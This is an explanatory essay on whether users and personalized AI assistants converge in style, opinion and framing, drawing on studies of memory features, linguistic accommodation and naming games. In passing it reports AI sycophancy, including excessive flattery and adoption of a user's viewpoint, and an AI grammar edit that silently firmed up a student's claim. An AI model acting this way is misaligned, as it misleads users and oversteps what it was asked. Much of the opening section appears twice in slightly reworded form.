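# Do Users and Their Personalized AI Assistants Grow Alike? Convergence in Language and Opinion

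## What convergence between a user and an assistant means

A user and an AI assistant converge when they become more alike on a stated measure, regardless of which one changed. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. Many people use the same assistant for months, for work and for private matters, and it can store facts about them. People who talk with each other tend to pick up each other's words and phrases, which linguists call accommodation. Something similar could happen between a person and an assistant. The person may adopt the assistant's wording and its perspective on an issue, or the assistant's answers may come to fit the person.

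In an invented example, Ruth works in a town's transport office and starts using an assistant in January. Her messages are short and blunt, and the assistant answers in long, even paragraphs with headings. The town is considering a charge on cars that enter the centre. Ruth opposes it because people on night shifts would have to pay and have no bus to take instead. When she asks the assistant about the charge, it lists arguments for and against, starting with air quality and traffic flow.

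By July the assistant answers Ruth in short sentences, and when the charge comes up, it mentions the night-shift workers first. Ruth's memos now have headings. She is still against the charge, but at meetings she now also talks about traffic flow, arguing that drivers will just detour through the suburbs.

### Style, opinion and framing

Ruth and the assistant write more alike than they used to. Ruth still opposes the charge and the assistant still takes no side, but each now brings up considerations that only the other raised in January.

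Style is how a text is written: its sentence length, vocabulary, layout, and function words such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations, which reflect manner more than topic. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) treats a writer's style as a probability distribution over such features, in effect a table of how often each one appears. An opinion is a position on a question that can be put to both the user and the assistant. In the experiment in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, participants rated how far they agreed with a controversial statement, and the researchers had the model rate the same statement after the conversation.

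Framing is the choice of considerations, categories and terms used to present an issue, separate from the side taken. A model can describe a news article from a liberal or a conservative angle without endorsing either, as Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. A rating of agreement would not detect this, so they showed people political explanations that a model had produced with and without those people's past chats, and asked how well each explanation reflected their views.

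There is some evidence that sharing a user's opinions and sharing their style have different effects. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 people talked with assistants prompted to take on particular opinions and personality traits. Participants found the assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. A matching personality had weak effects or none, and introverts rated introverted assistants as less trustworthy and less competent. Personality is not quite the same as style, but *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) comes closer to testing style, in an experiment on decisions that people make with AI help. Participants noticed when the assistant communicated like them, but the match did not change what they chose. There was clearer evidence that framing affected their decisions. All of this happened within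 one task, and a familiar manner might still build trust over many sessions.

So we can't treat evidence of one kind of convergence as evidence of another. For example, a study showing that an assistant has picked up Ruth's sentence length doesn't show whether their opinions on the car charge have converged.

### How a gap can close

Suppose somebody measures average sentence length. In January Ruth writes 10 words to a sentence and the assistant 22, a gap of 12 words. In July the gap is 2. Quite different histories lead there:

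| What happened | Ruth in July | Assistant in July | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth moved | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| The assistant moved | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Both moved toward each other | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| Both moved toward a third point | 28 | 30 | 2 |

The last row is the easiest to misread. Ruth's office may have a template for council reports, full of long legal sentences. She learns it from her colleagues, and the assistant follows it because she pastes it into the chat. The two end up alike, though neither has influenced the other. Colleagues, reviewers, professional conventions and everything else a person reads can all act as this kind of third point. The company may also replace the underlying model during those six months, which can suddenly shrink or widen the gap for reasons unrelated to Ruth.

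The direction of influence is how much of the narrowing between user and assistant comes from each side's movement. Jiang and colleagues classified 166 pairs of a person and a chatbot by this measure after a debate of at least ten minutes. In 133 pairs, the gap in opinion narrowed without the two trading positions. The chatbot moved more in 89 of these, the person moved more in 36, and they moved equally in 8. In another 8 pairs, one side moved so far that the two traded positions, which could be missed by comparing only the size of the gap before and after. The remaining 25 pairs did not converge.

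The setting was unusual, though, because the researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4o, to start on the opposite side from each participant. It was giving up an assigned position, and an ordinary assistant that starts near neutral has less distance to move. The counts therefore illustrate the categories better than they predict what would happen in Ruth's case.

### What people write with help and what they think

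Ruth's July memos are also a poor guide to her own language and opinions. If the assistant drafted half of a memo, comparing that memo with the assistant's prose partly compares the assistant with itself. Similarly, the position a text takes (an expressed opinion) may differ from what the person believes when nobody is helping (a held opinion).

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference between a change in writing and a change in opinion. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side, and heavy users were more likely to report that the writing was not in their own voice. These results do not establish that the assistant made people neutral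 on the question. Participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view may have used it more. They may also have held opinions that their essays did not express.

The same researchers also ran essays that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, through several models. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Told to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which made the claim firmer and added a condition. The researchers had the essay edited years later, for the study, so the edit can't have changed the student's mind.

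Finding out whether a person has changed requires an unassisted sample, which is writing, speech or an opinion that the person gives without the assistant. For example, if Ruth uses headings in a note to her sister while the assistant is closed, she has picked up the habit herself.

### How an assistant adapts without retraining

The assistant adapts differently from Ruth, through changes in the text that the model receives before it answers, which can come from several places. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text, and in ordinary use these stay the same however long Ruth talks to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes personalization similarly, as a system adapting to what it knows or can infer about a user, although the model wasn't trained on that user's information.

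- **The current conversation.** The model receives the earlier messages along with the new one, so Ruth's blunt manner is in front of it from her first line.
- **Saved memories.** These are separate facts from earlier chats, such as where Ruth works.
- **A profile summary.** Software condenses many past chats, or a questionnaire, into a description of the user.
- **Custom instructions.** Ruth writes these herself, for instance "keep it short". OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* separates such direct guidance from memory, which draws on information that develops across conversations.

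How a product picks out and retrieves these notes varies, but they reach the model as added text. (Researchers have also trained models further on one person's social media posts. That does change the parameters.)

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a newer memory system, shows how much the added text can change an answer. In its example, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT proposes the waterfront, the old neighbourhoods and the food halls. With memory, it proposes a plan around wildlife and photography, with breaks for air conditioning and a warning against cramped seating. This example doesn't involve opinions, but the same mechanism would put night-shift workers at the top of an answer about a car charge.

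Convergence depends partly on what companies choose to store. Claude's memory covers communication preferences but by default leaves out politics and religious beliefs, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. With those settings, the assistant retains more from month to month about Ruth's manner than about her politics, which makes her manner easier to match, although she may reveal her politics again in any conversation.

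A model's default behaviour is how it answers with no information about the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to act, uses "default" for behaviour in the absence of other instructions, and lets both the businesses that build on Claude and their users adjust it within limits. Defaults give a fixed point to measure from. If Ruth asks her question about the charge in a ChatGPT temporary chat, which can run without memories or custom instructions, and again in her usual chat, the difference shows how far her stored information has moved the answer. Ruth can't set aside whatever she has picked up from the assistant in the same way.

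Some adaptation is just good service, and sycophancy refers to adaptation that is excessive. Jain and colleagues distinguish agreement sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation or flattery of the user, from perspective sycophancy, which is excessive adoption of the user's viewpoint in a response. The two can occur together or separately. An assistant can tell Ruth her memo is brilliant without changing its position on the car charge, or explain the charge entirely from its opponents' standpoint without complimenting her. Convergence by itself isn't sycophancy, since nobody would object to shorter sentences for a reader who likes them. Measuring the distance between user and assistant can't determine where "excessive" begins, because that is a value judgment, as Jain and colleagues accept in the case of perspective.

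### Likeness within a pair and likeness across users

Suppose Ruth and Omar use the same AI product, and each ends up writing exactly like their own assistant. If only the assistants changed, Ruth and Omar still write as differently from each other as they did before. If Ruth and Omar both moved toward the model's single style, they now also write like each other. This is homogenization, in which the texts or ideas of different people become more alike. The gap between each user and their assistant is zero in both cases, so the direction of influence is needed to tell them apart.

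Thejaswi and colleagues work this out mathematically. In their model each author has a preferred style $r$ and, over many rounds of use, settles on a compromise between it and the assistant's style $q$:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda q$$

Here $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1, is the strength of the author's pull toward the assistant. If everybody uses the same unchanging model and has the same $\lambda$, the difference between any two authors' styles shrinks to $(1-\lambda)$ times the difference between their preferred styles. At $\lambda = 0.5$, authors who start from their preferred styles end up half as far from the assistant as they began, and half as far from one another.

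If each author instead has a personal model that learns only from that author, then for any $\lambda$ below 1, both settle on the author's preferred style. Author and model match exactly, and the authors keep all their differences from one another. Actual products probably fall somewhere in between, adding personal text to a common default. For example, if two thirds of what each model learns comes from its own author and one third from the average of all authors, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the authors keep three quarters of their differences.

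These results come from equations and simulated authors, and they concern only style. They also rest on the assumption that the preferred style $r$ never changes. If months of use change what Ruth likes to read and write, a personal model will follow those changes, and the protection will be weaker than the formula suggests.

Jiang and colleagues also warn that chatbots that adapt too readily may erode the diversity of viewpoints. I don't think this conflicts with what Thejaswi and colleagues conclude, although the two seem opposed.

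## What convergence between a user and an assistant means

Convergence between a user and an AI assistant means that the distance between them on a stated measure shrinks, whichever side changes. The user may adopt the assistant's wording and its angle on an issue, or the assistant's answers may come to fit the user. People who talk with each other tend to pick up each other's words and phrases, which linguists call accommodation, and something similar could happen between a person and an assistant. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. Many people use the same assistant for months, for work and for private matters, and it can store facts about them.

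In an invented case, Ruth works in a town's transport office and starts using an assistant in January. Her messages are short and blunt, and the assistant answers in long, even paragraphs with headings. The town is considering a charge on cars that enter the centre. Ruth opposes it because night-shift workers would have to pay and have no bus to take instead. When she asks the assistant about the charge, it lists arguments for and against, starting with air quality and traffic flow.

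By July the assistant answers Ruth in short sentences, and when the charge comes up, it mentions the night-shift workers first. Ruth's own memos now have headings. She still opposes the charge, but at meetings she also talks about traffic flow, saying that drivers will just detour through the suburbs.

### Style, opinion and framing

Ruth and the assistant now write more alike. Ruth still opposes the charge, and the assistant still takes no side. But Ruth now talks about traffic flow, and the assistant's answers put her night-shift workers first.

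Style is the way a text is written, including its sentence length, vocabulary, layout, and function words such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations, which reflect manner more than topic. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) treat a writer's style as a probability distribution over such features, which describes how often each one appears. An opinion is a position on a question that can be put to both the user and the assistant. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues asked participants to rate how far they agreed with a controversial statement, and had the model rate the same statement after the conversation.

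Framing is harder to measure. It is the choice of considerations, categories and terms used to present an issue, apart from the side taken. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that a model can describe a news article from a liberal or a conservative angle without endorsing either. A rating of agreement would miss that difference, so they showed participants political explanations that a model had produced with and without the participants' past chats, and asked how well each explanation reflected their views.

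There is some evidence that these kinds of likeness affect people differently. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 people talked with assistants prompted to take on particular opinions and personality traits. Participants found the assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. A matching personality had weak effects or none, and introverts rated introverted assistants as less trustworthy and competent. Personality is not quite the same as style, but *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on decisions that people make with AI help, comes closer to testing style. Its participants noticed when the assistant communicated like them, but the match did not change what they chose. The evidence for an effect of framing was clearer. All of this happened within one task, so a familiar manner might still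 build trust over many sessions.

Evidence of one kind of convergence is not evidence of another. If a study finds that an assistant has adopted Ruth's sentence length, it hasn't shown whether their opinions on the car charge have converged.

### How a gap can close

Suppose somebody measures average sentence length. In January Ruth writes 10 words to a sentence and the assistant 22, a gap of 12 words. In July the gap is 2. Quite different histories lead there:

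| What happened | Ruth in July | Assistant in July | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth moved | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| The assistant moved | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Both moved toward each other | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| Both moved toward a third point | 28 | 30 | 2 |

Movement toward a third point is the easiest to misread. Ruth's office may have a template for council reports, full of long legal sentences. She learns the style from her colleagues, and the assistant follows it because she pastes the template into the chat. The two end up writing alike although neither has influenced the other's style. Reviewers, professional conventions and everything else a person reads can have the same effect. The company may also replace the underlying model during those six months, which can shrink or widen the gap overnight for reasons unrelated to Ruth.

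The direction of influence is how much of the narrowing in a gap comes from the user's movement and how much from the assistant's. Jiang and colleagues sorted 166 person-chatbot pairs this way after a debate of at least ten minutes. In 133 pairs, the gap in opinion narrowed without the two swapping positions. The chatbot had moved more in 89 of these, the person had moved more in 36, and they had moved equally in 8. In another 8 pairs, the two swapped positions, which a comparison of only the gaps before and after could hide. The remaining 25 pairs did not converge.

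The setting was unusual, though, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to start on the opposite side from each participant. It was giving up an assigned position, and an ordinary assistant that starts near neutral has less distance to move. The counts therefore illustrate the categories better than they predict what would happen with Ruth.

### What people write with help and what they think

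Ruth's July memos are also a poor guide to how she writes on her own. If the assistant drafted half of a memo, comparing that memo with the assistant's prose partly compares the assistant with itself. Opinions pose the same problem, because the position a text takes (an expressed opinion) may differ from what the person believes when nobody is helping (a held opinion).

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why convergence in language should be distinguished from convergence in opinion. The researchers asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side, and heavy users more often reported that the writing was not in their own voice. But participants decided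 how much to use the assistant, and those without a firm view may have used it more. A neutral essay also does not prove that its writer is neutral. The study therefore does not establish that the assistant made people neutral about money.

The same researchers also ran essays that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, through several models. One student had concluded that, since the perks did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps", reversed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and added that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit came years later, for the study, so it changed the text but can't have changed the student's mind.

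Finding out whether a person has changed requires an unassisted sample, which is writing, speech or an opinion that the person gives without the assistant. If Ruth writes a note to her sister without the assistant and still puts headings in it, she has picked up the habit herself.

### How an assistant adapts without retraining

The assistant, by contrast, adapts to Ruth through the text it receives before it answers, which can come from several places. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text, and these stay the same while she talks to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes personalization as a system adapting to what it knows or can infer about a user, even though the model's training did not include that user's information.

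- The current conversation: the model receives the earlier messages along with the new one, so Ruth's blunt manner is in front of it from her first line.
- Saved memories, which are separate facts from earlier chats, such as where Ruth works.
- A profile summary, for which software condenses many past chats, or a questionnaire, into a description of the user.
- Custom instructions, which Ruth writes herself, for instance "keep it short". OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* separates such direct guidance from memory, which draws on information that develops across conversations.

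Products differ in how they pick out and retrieve these notes, but the notes reach the model as added text. (Researchers have also trained models further on one person's social media posts. That does change the parameters.)

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a newer memory system, shows how much the added text can change an answer. A user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the waterfront, the old neighbourhoods and the food halls. With memory, it suggests a plan built around wildlife and photography, with breaks in air conditioning and a warning about cramped seating. A holiday plan doesn't involve opinions, but the same mechanism could make an answer about a car charge begin with night-shift workers.

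How well an assistant can match its user over time depends partly on what the company chooses to store. Claude's memory covers communication preferences but by default leaves out politics and religious beliefs, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. With those settings, the assistant keeps more information from month to month that helps it match Ruth's manner than her politics, although she may reveal her politics again in any conversation.

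A model's default behaviour is how it answers with no information about the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to act, uses "default" for behaviour in the absence of other instructions, and lets both the businesses that build on Claude and their users adjust it within limits. Defaults give a fixed point to measure from. For example, ChatGPT has a temporary chat that can run without memories or custom instructions. If Ruth asks about the charge there and again in her usual chat, the difference gives an idea of how far her stored information has moved the answer. Ruth can't switch off the assistant's influence on her in the same way, because any habits she has picked up from it can stay with her after she closes the window.

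Convergence is not sycophancy in itself. Some adaptation is just good service, such as writing shorter sentences for a reader who likes them, and sycophancy refers to the excess. Jain and colleagues distinguish agreement sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation or flattery of the user, from perspective sycophancy, which is excessive adoption of the user's viewpoint in a response. The two can occur together or separately. An assistant can tell Ruth her memo is brilliant without changing its position on the car charge, or explain the charge entirely from its opponents' standpoint without complimenting her. Where adaptation becomes excessive is a value judgment, as Jain and colleagues accept in the case of perspective, so measuring the distance between user and assistant cannot settle it.

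### Likeness within a pair and likeness across users

Suppose Ruth and Omar use the same product, and each ends up writing exactly like their assistant. If only the assistants changed, Ruth and Omar still write as differently from each other as they did before. But if both of them moved toward the model's single style, they now also write like each other. This is homogenization, in which the texts or ideas of different people become more alike. The gap between each user and their assistant is zero in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing who moved toward whom.

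Thejaswi and colleagues work this out mathematically. In their model each author has a preferred style $r$ and, over many rounds of use, settles on a compromise between it and the assistant's style $q$:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda q$$

Here $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1, is the strength of the assistant's pull on the author's style. If everybody uses the same unchanging model and has the same $\lambda$, the difference between any two authors' styles shrinks to $(1-\lambda)$ times the difference between their preferred styles. At $\lambda = 0.5$, authors who start from their preferred styles end up half as far from the assistant and half as far from one another as they began.

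If each author instead has a personal model that learns only from that author, then for any $\lambda$ below 1 both settle on the author's preferred style, so they match perfectly and the authors keep all their differences. Actual products probably fall between this case and a single shared model, because they combine a common default with personal text. For example, if two thirds of the new material for each model comes from its own author and one third from the average of all authors, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the authors keep three quarters of their differences.

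These results come from equations and simulated authors, and they concern only style. They also assume that the preferred style $r$ never changes. If months of use change what Ruth likes to read and write, a personal model will adapt to her new preferences, and the protection will be weaker than the formula implies.

On opinions, Jiang and colleagues warn that chatbots which adapt too readily may erode the diversity of viewpoints. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite conclusion that Thejaswi and colleagues reach about personal models, because Ruth and Omar can go on disagreeing with each other while each meets less and less disagreement from the assistant.

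### From one turn to many years

How long researchers observe a pair limits which of these movements they can see. The shortest unit of observation is a turn, which is one message and the reply to it. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measures how much more likely a reply is to contain a feature, such as a negation, when the previous message had it, and scores the person and the model separately. A pair can keep converging even when the score is steady, because small echoes at a constant rate can add up over a conversation.

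Convergence can be studied within a single conversation, which lasts minutes or hours, as in the debates of Jiang and colleagues. It can also be studied over weeks or months, as the stored notes pile up and the person has time to form habits. Studies with real users cover the short end of that longer range. Akbulut and colleagues followed 992 people for five days, and Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chats from 38 people.

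Over years, convergence can involve whole populations. Companies may train new models on what people write, some of it with the help of older models, which would change the models' defaults. In the equations of Thejaswi and colleagues, this retraining shifts the shared style toward the writers' own preferences. But as long as all writers feel the same pull to conform, they end up exactly as close to one another as they would with a model that never changed.

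## Why speakers adopt each other's words

Two people naming the same thing independently usually choose different terms. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) describes an experiment in which people in different conversations had only a 10% chance of choosing the same term for a common object. Within a conversation, partners soon settle on one term and keep using it. Researchers can use chat logs to measure how often a user and a chatbot match each other's language, but they need experiments to find out why. Psychologists have proposed three main explanations, which lead to different expectations about a machine partner.

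### Social motives, priming and pacts

Communication accommodation theory, developed by the social psychologist Howard Giles, explains the matching by social motives. People talk more like a partner they like or want to please. They may also talk less like a partner they dislike or disagree with, as *Interpersonal Agreement and Disagreement During Face-to-Face Dialogue* notes. Imitation can also bring rewards. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) cites a study in which waitresses got larger tips when they repeated orders exactly than when they paraphrased them.

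This should carry over to a machine if people treat it as a social being, and to some extent they do. The same review covers experiments in which people avoided criticizing a computer directly and did more work for one that had helped them earlier. But people have no obvious reason to value a computer's goodwill above a person's, so Branigan and colleagues expect social motives to produce no more accommodation toward computers than toward people. The theory also allows for speakers to move away from each other's style. If Ruth found the assistant's polished manner irritating, she might write more bluntly than before.

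Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, proposed that speakers match each other mostly through priming, which requires no motive. In their interactive alignment account, hearing or reading a word activates it in memory, and the activation lasts long enough to make the word easier to reuse. Sentence structures are primed the same way. In one picture-describing game, people who had just heard "the pirate giving the book to the swimmer" tended to use the same construction for a different picture, instead of the equally good form "giving the swimmer the book". Matching words encourages matching structures, and eventually a shared understanding of the situation. Since priming doesn't depend on who produced the words, people should pick up a machine's words about as readily as a person's, provided they pay the same attention.

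Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark's explanation is that partners come to an agreement. A speaker who calls something "the rainbow fish" is proposing a way to see it, which the partner can accept, change or reject. Once they have settled on a name, they have a conceptual pact. The obvious rival explanation is that speakers simply choose the shortest name that picks out the right object, afresh each time. Brennan and Clark designed an experiment in which the two explanations lead to different names:

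1. Two people who cannot see each other get identical sets of picture cards, and talk until they have put them in the same order. The set contains one fish, one dog, one shoe and one car, so "the fish" is enough.
2. They repeat the task with a set that contains several of each. Now they need longer names, such as "the rainbow fish".
3. They go back to the original set, where "the fish" would again be enough.

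Speakers used exactly the same term as in the second stage 46 to 52% of the time, even though a name without "rainbow" would have been enough and they had referred to 11 other objects, on average, since last naming that one. They were therefore not just choosing the shortest sufficient name. Leaving out even one descriptive word counted as a change. People were more likely to keep the long name after four rounds with the crowded set than after one.

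In a further experiment, some speakers went back to the original cards with the same partner and others with a new one. Those with a new partner were more likely to switch to the short name, which suggests that speakers kept the long name partly because they had shared it with their old partner. Brennan considers two explanations. The old partner's presence may remind speakers of the long name, or the new partner may show that the extra detail is unnecessary. One new partner said "yeah" before the speaker had finished describing a fish "with different colors", and from then on the pair just said "fish".

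A machine could take part in a pact if it tracked which names its partner had accepted and then stuck to those names. Repeating a name isn't enough to show that it does this. *When conceptual pacts are broken* points out that people may reuse an expression because they have agreed on a way of viewing the object, or only because they already associate the expression with the object.

### Why partners also diverge

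Ordinary conversation contains less imitation than these theories might suggest. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, looked for repeated sentence structures in two collections of everyday British conversation totaling about 100,000 turns. They compared each turn with the partner's five preceding turns. To measure how much similarity arises by chance, they built fake conversations by interleaving one person's real turns with random turns from other people. They also corrected for repeated words, because reusing a verb often requires reusing the structure that goes with it.

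After this correction, people repeated their partner's structures less often than chance would predict in the very next turn. The shortfall was small (0.024 in one collection and 0.011 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1) and faded within a few turns. Priming should produce nearly the reverse, with the most repetition right after a structure and less later on. Healey and colleagues don't deny that priming exists, but conclude that the need to respond to what the other person said overwhelms it. For example, when someone remarks that it is Eileen's anniversary and the answer is "Oh bugger Eileen!", the reply repeats the name but in a different kind of sentence, because it serves a different purpose.

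Partners' roles can also make their language less alike. *Who Accommodates Whom?* describes a view of dialogue in which partners match on some things while dividing the work between them, for example as narrator and listener. It cites a study of joint problem solving in which partners' words and sentence structures became less alike over time while their meanings became more alike. A user and an assistant have very different roles, since the user mostly asks and the assistant mostly explains. As Ruth learns how little she needs to type, her messages may get shorter while the answers stay long. A measure of length would then show divergence even though the two understand each other better.

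### Computers before language models

People were adopting computers' words long before chatbots were fluent. In two experiments reported by Brennan, students typed or spoke questions to a database, with an experimenter secretly playing the computer. A student might ask what college Aida attends and get the answer "the school Aida attends is Williams." Students had no need to change their wording, since the answer showed that "college" had been understood, but they still switched to the computer's word at the next opportunity 37% of the time in text and 58% in speech. When the computer first asked whether "college" meant "school", the rates were 94% in text and 88% in speech.

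Priming can explain part of this, because students adopted the computer's terms less often after a delay. But the rate in both experiments was still 59% when they had named several other things in between, which suggests that they also chose terms more deliberately. Brennan compares the 58% in speech with the 46 to 52% in the card experiments and judges that people adopt a computer's terms at least as readily as a person's. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different. The reasons may differ too, because a computer that couldn't negotiate left its users little choice but to learn its language.

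Later experiments separated what people believed about the partner from how the partner behaved. In five experiments reported in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues told participants that they were playing a picture-naming game with a person or with a computer, but every answer came from a script. Participants tended to repeat the partner's names for things in both text and speech. From the research up to 2010, Branigan and colleagues concluded that people generally accommodate more to computers than to other people, largely to make sure the computer understands. In a 2006 experiment that Wu and Cai (2026) discuss in *A model of rational interlocutors*, people also reused a computer's words more when a start-up screen presented it as a basic system than when it appeared advanced.

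Wu and Cai connect this with how adults talk to children and non-native speakers, whose expressions they also reuse more. In their model, a speaker weighs how likely this particular partner is to understand the words as intended against the effort involved. The less reliably a partner links words to meanings, the more effort is worth making, and a term the partner has already used is a safe choice.

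However, *Let’s Talk about Dialogue* summarizes experiments on spoken dialogue in which people matched a computer's words and sentence structures no more than a person's. A robotic voice that others had rated as less competent also made no difference. These results fit priming better than a deliberate effort to be understood.

The most useful clue to how people will adapt to a fluent model comes from an experiment with human partners. In *Lexical Alignment to Non-native Speakers*, Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues found that native English speakers reused non-native partners' words more than native partners', but only when they had no evidence of how well the partner was doing at the task. Ruth sees every day that the assistant understands "congestion charge", "car toll" and "that stupid fee" equally well, so she has little reason to learn its preferred term in order to be understood. The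 extra accommodation that people give a limited machine should therefore fade. Priming should remain, and Ruth reads far more of the assistant's prose than students in the 1990s read of a database's. It is hard to say from theory alone whether she adopts more or fewer of its words than they did.

### Naming games with language models

Several groups have tested language models in naming games that resemble Brennan and Clark's card game. One player, the director, describes pictures that have no obvious names, and the other, the matcher, has to find them. Over repeated rounds, human pairs normally become more accurate, and their descriptions get shorter and more consistent. Researchers call these short, stable names conventions and treat them as a sign that a pair is drawing on its earlier rounds.

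In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 89 pairs play a game of describing photographs of 12 baskets. Each pair played four rounds by typed chat in about an hour. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, and it saw the whole chat history. In 32 pairs both players were human, in 22 a person directed the model, in 17 the model directed a person, and in 18 both players were copies of the model. Only the human pairs improved significantly, from 80% accuracy to over 90%, and they used fewer and fewer words. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent". When the model directed a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round, while the model kept adding new words to its descriptions. When a person directed the model, accuracy stayed low despite a great deal of typing.

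Part of this happened because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, not because it failed to build conventions. In follow-up tests with two copies of GPT-5.2, accuracy in the last round was 92 to 100% with reasoning on and 77% with it off. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in the tests with reasoning on, because accuracy didn't rise steadily and the descriptions stayed long. But scores that high had little room to rise, and the team ran each setting only once or twice and never with a human partner.

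In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) did use some reasoning with GPT-5 and found a more interesting pattern. Their 109 participants played 50 turns with either another person or the model. The partners swapped roles every turn and learned each time whether the matcher had chosen correctly. The pictures were ten tangrams, figures built from simple geometric shapes, and each appeared once in each of five blocks. Overlap in the table is the number of words shared by two successive descriptions of the same figure, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

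| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the end | Overlap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 | 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 56 | about twice the human figure |

Two copies of GPT-5 settled on stable descriptions that worked but never made them short. *Shaping Shared Languages* likewise describes models that made an artificial language more structured by using it with one another. The mixed pairs that Jones and colleagues observed gained accuracy about as steadily as the human pairs, but they started much lower and never caught up. Overlap started at about 0.23 in both the mixed and the human pairs but rose much less in the mixed pairs.

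One reason may be a difference in how people and GPT-5 described the figures. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while the model mostly described shapes and angles. People often proposed short names that the model didn't adopt. Also, when GPT-5 directed a person, whether a description had worked made no reliable difference to how closely the model kept to it the next time. In every other pairing, directors kept closer to their previous description of a figure if it had worked than if it had failed.

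In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. The mixed pairs' messages became as short as those of human pairs and their accuracy improved slightly, but both accuracy and overlap remained below the human level. The same instructions worked very well between two copies of the model, so GPT-5 could produce short, stable names, but it did not establish them as well with people.

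### Whether the agreement belongs to the pair

Two copies of one model might use the same words because both would have chosen them anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, using 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and recordings of 42 human pairs, all describing tangrams. They made artificial pairs by combining a round from one real pair with a round from another, matched for the figure and the stage of the game. Both contributors had described the figure before, but never to each other, so any similarity between their descriptions can't come from a shared history.

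Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among the GPT-5 agents, about 98% of turns contained one in both kinds of pair, so the agents would have had most of their shared words in common even with agents they had never talked to.

A weakness of this measure is that 98% leaves almost no room for real pairs to score higher. The agents' turns were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly all of them were bound to contain something shared. A second measure, of how much shared material the pairs produced over time, showed a modest difference between real and artificial agent pairs. The lengths of the descriptions are stronger evidence that agents and people behaved differently. By late in the session, human pairs were using about 30% as many content words as at the start, while agents were using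 about 90%. But the agents' games ended early whenever one gave the answer away, so they had fewer chances to return to a figure.

Wang and colleagues' comparison is useful for Ruth's case, although they did not pair people with models. Suppose she starts writing "modal shift" because the assistant keeps using it. If the assistant uses the term with everybody who asks about traffic, she has adopted the model's default, and the two have converged without developing any language of their own. Omar may have adopted the same default.

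### Whether it matters that the partner is an AI

In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) varied both whether the partner was a person or an AI and which one the participant thought it was. In their game, two players each write a word and reveal it at the same time, then repeat with new words until they match or have played 16 rounds. Twenty people in the United Kingdom each played 16 games, some with another person and some with GPT-4o. The label on the partner was false in half the games.

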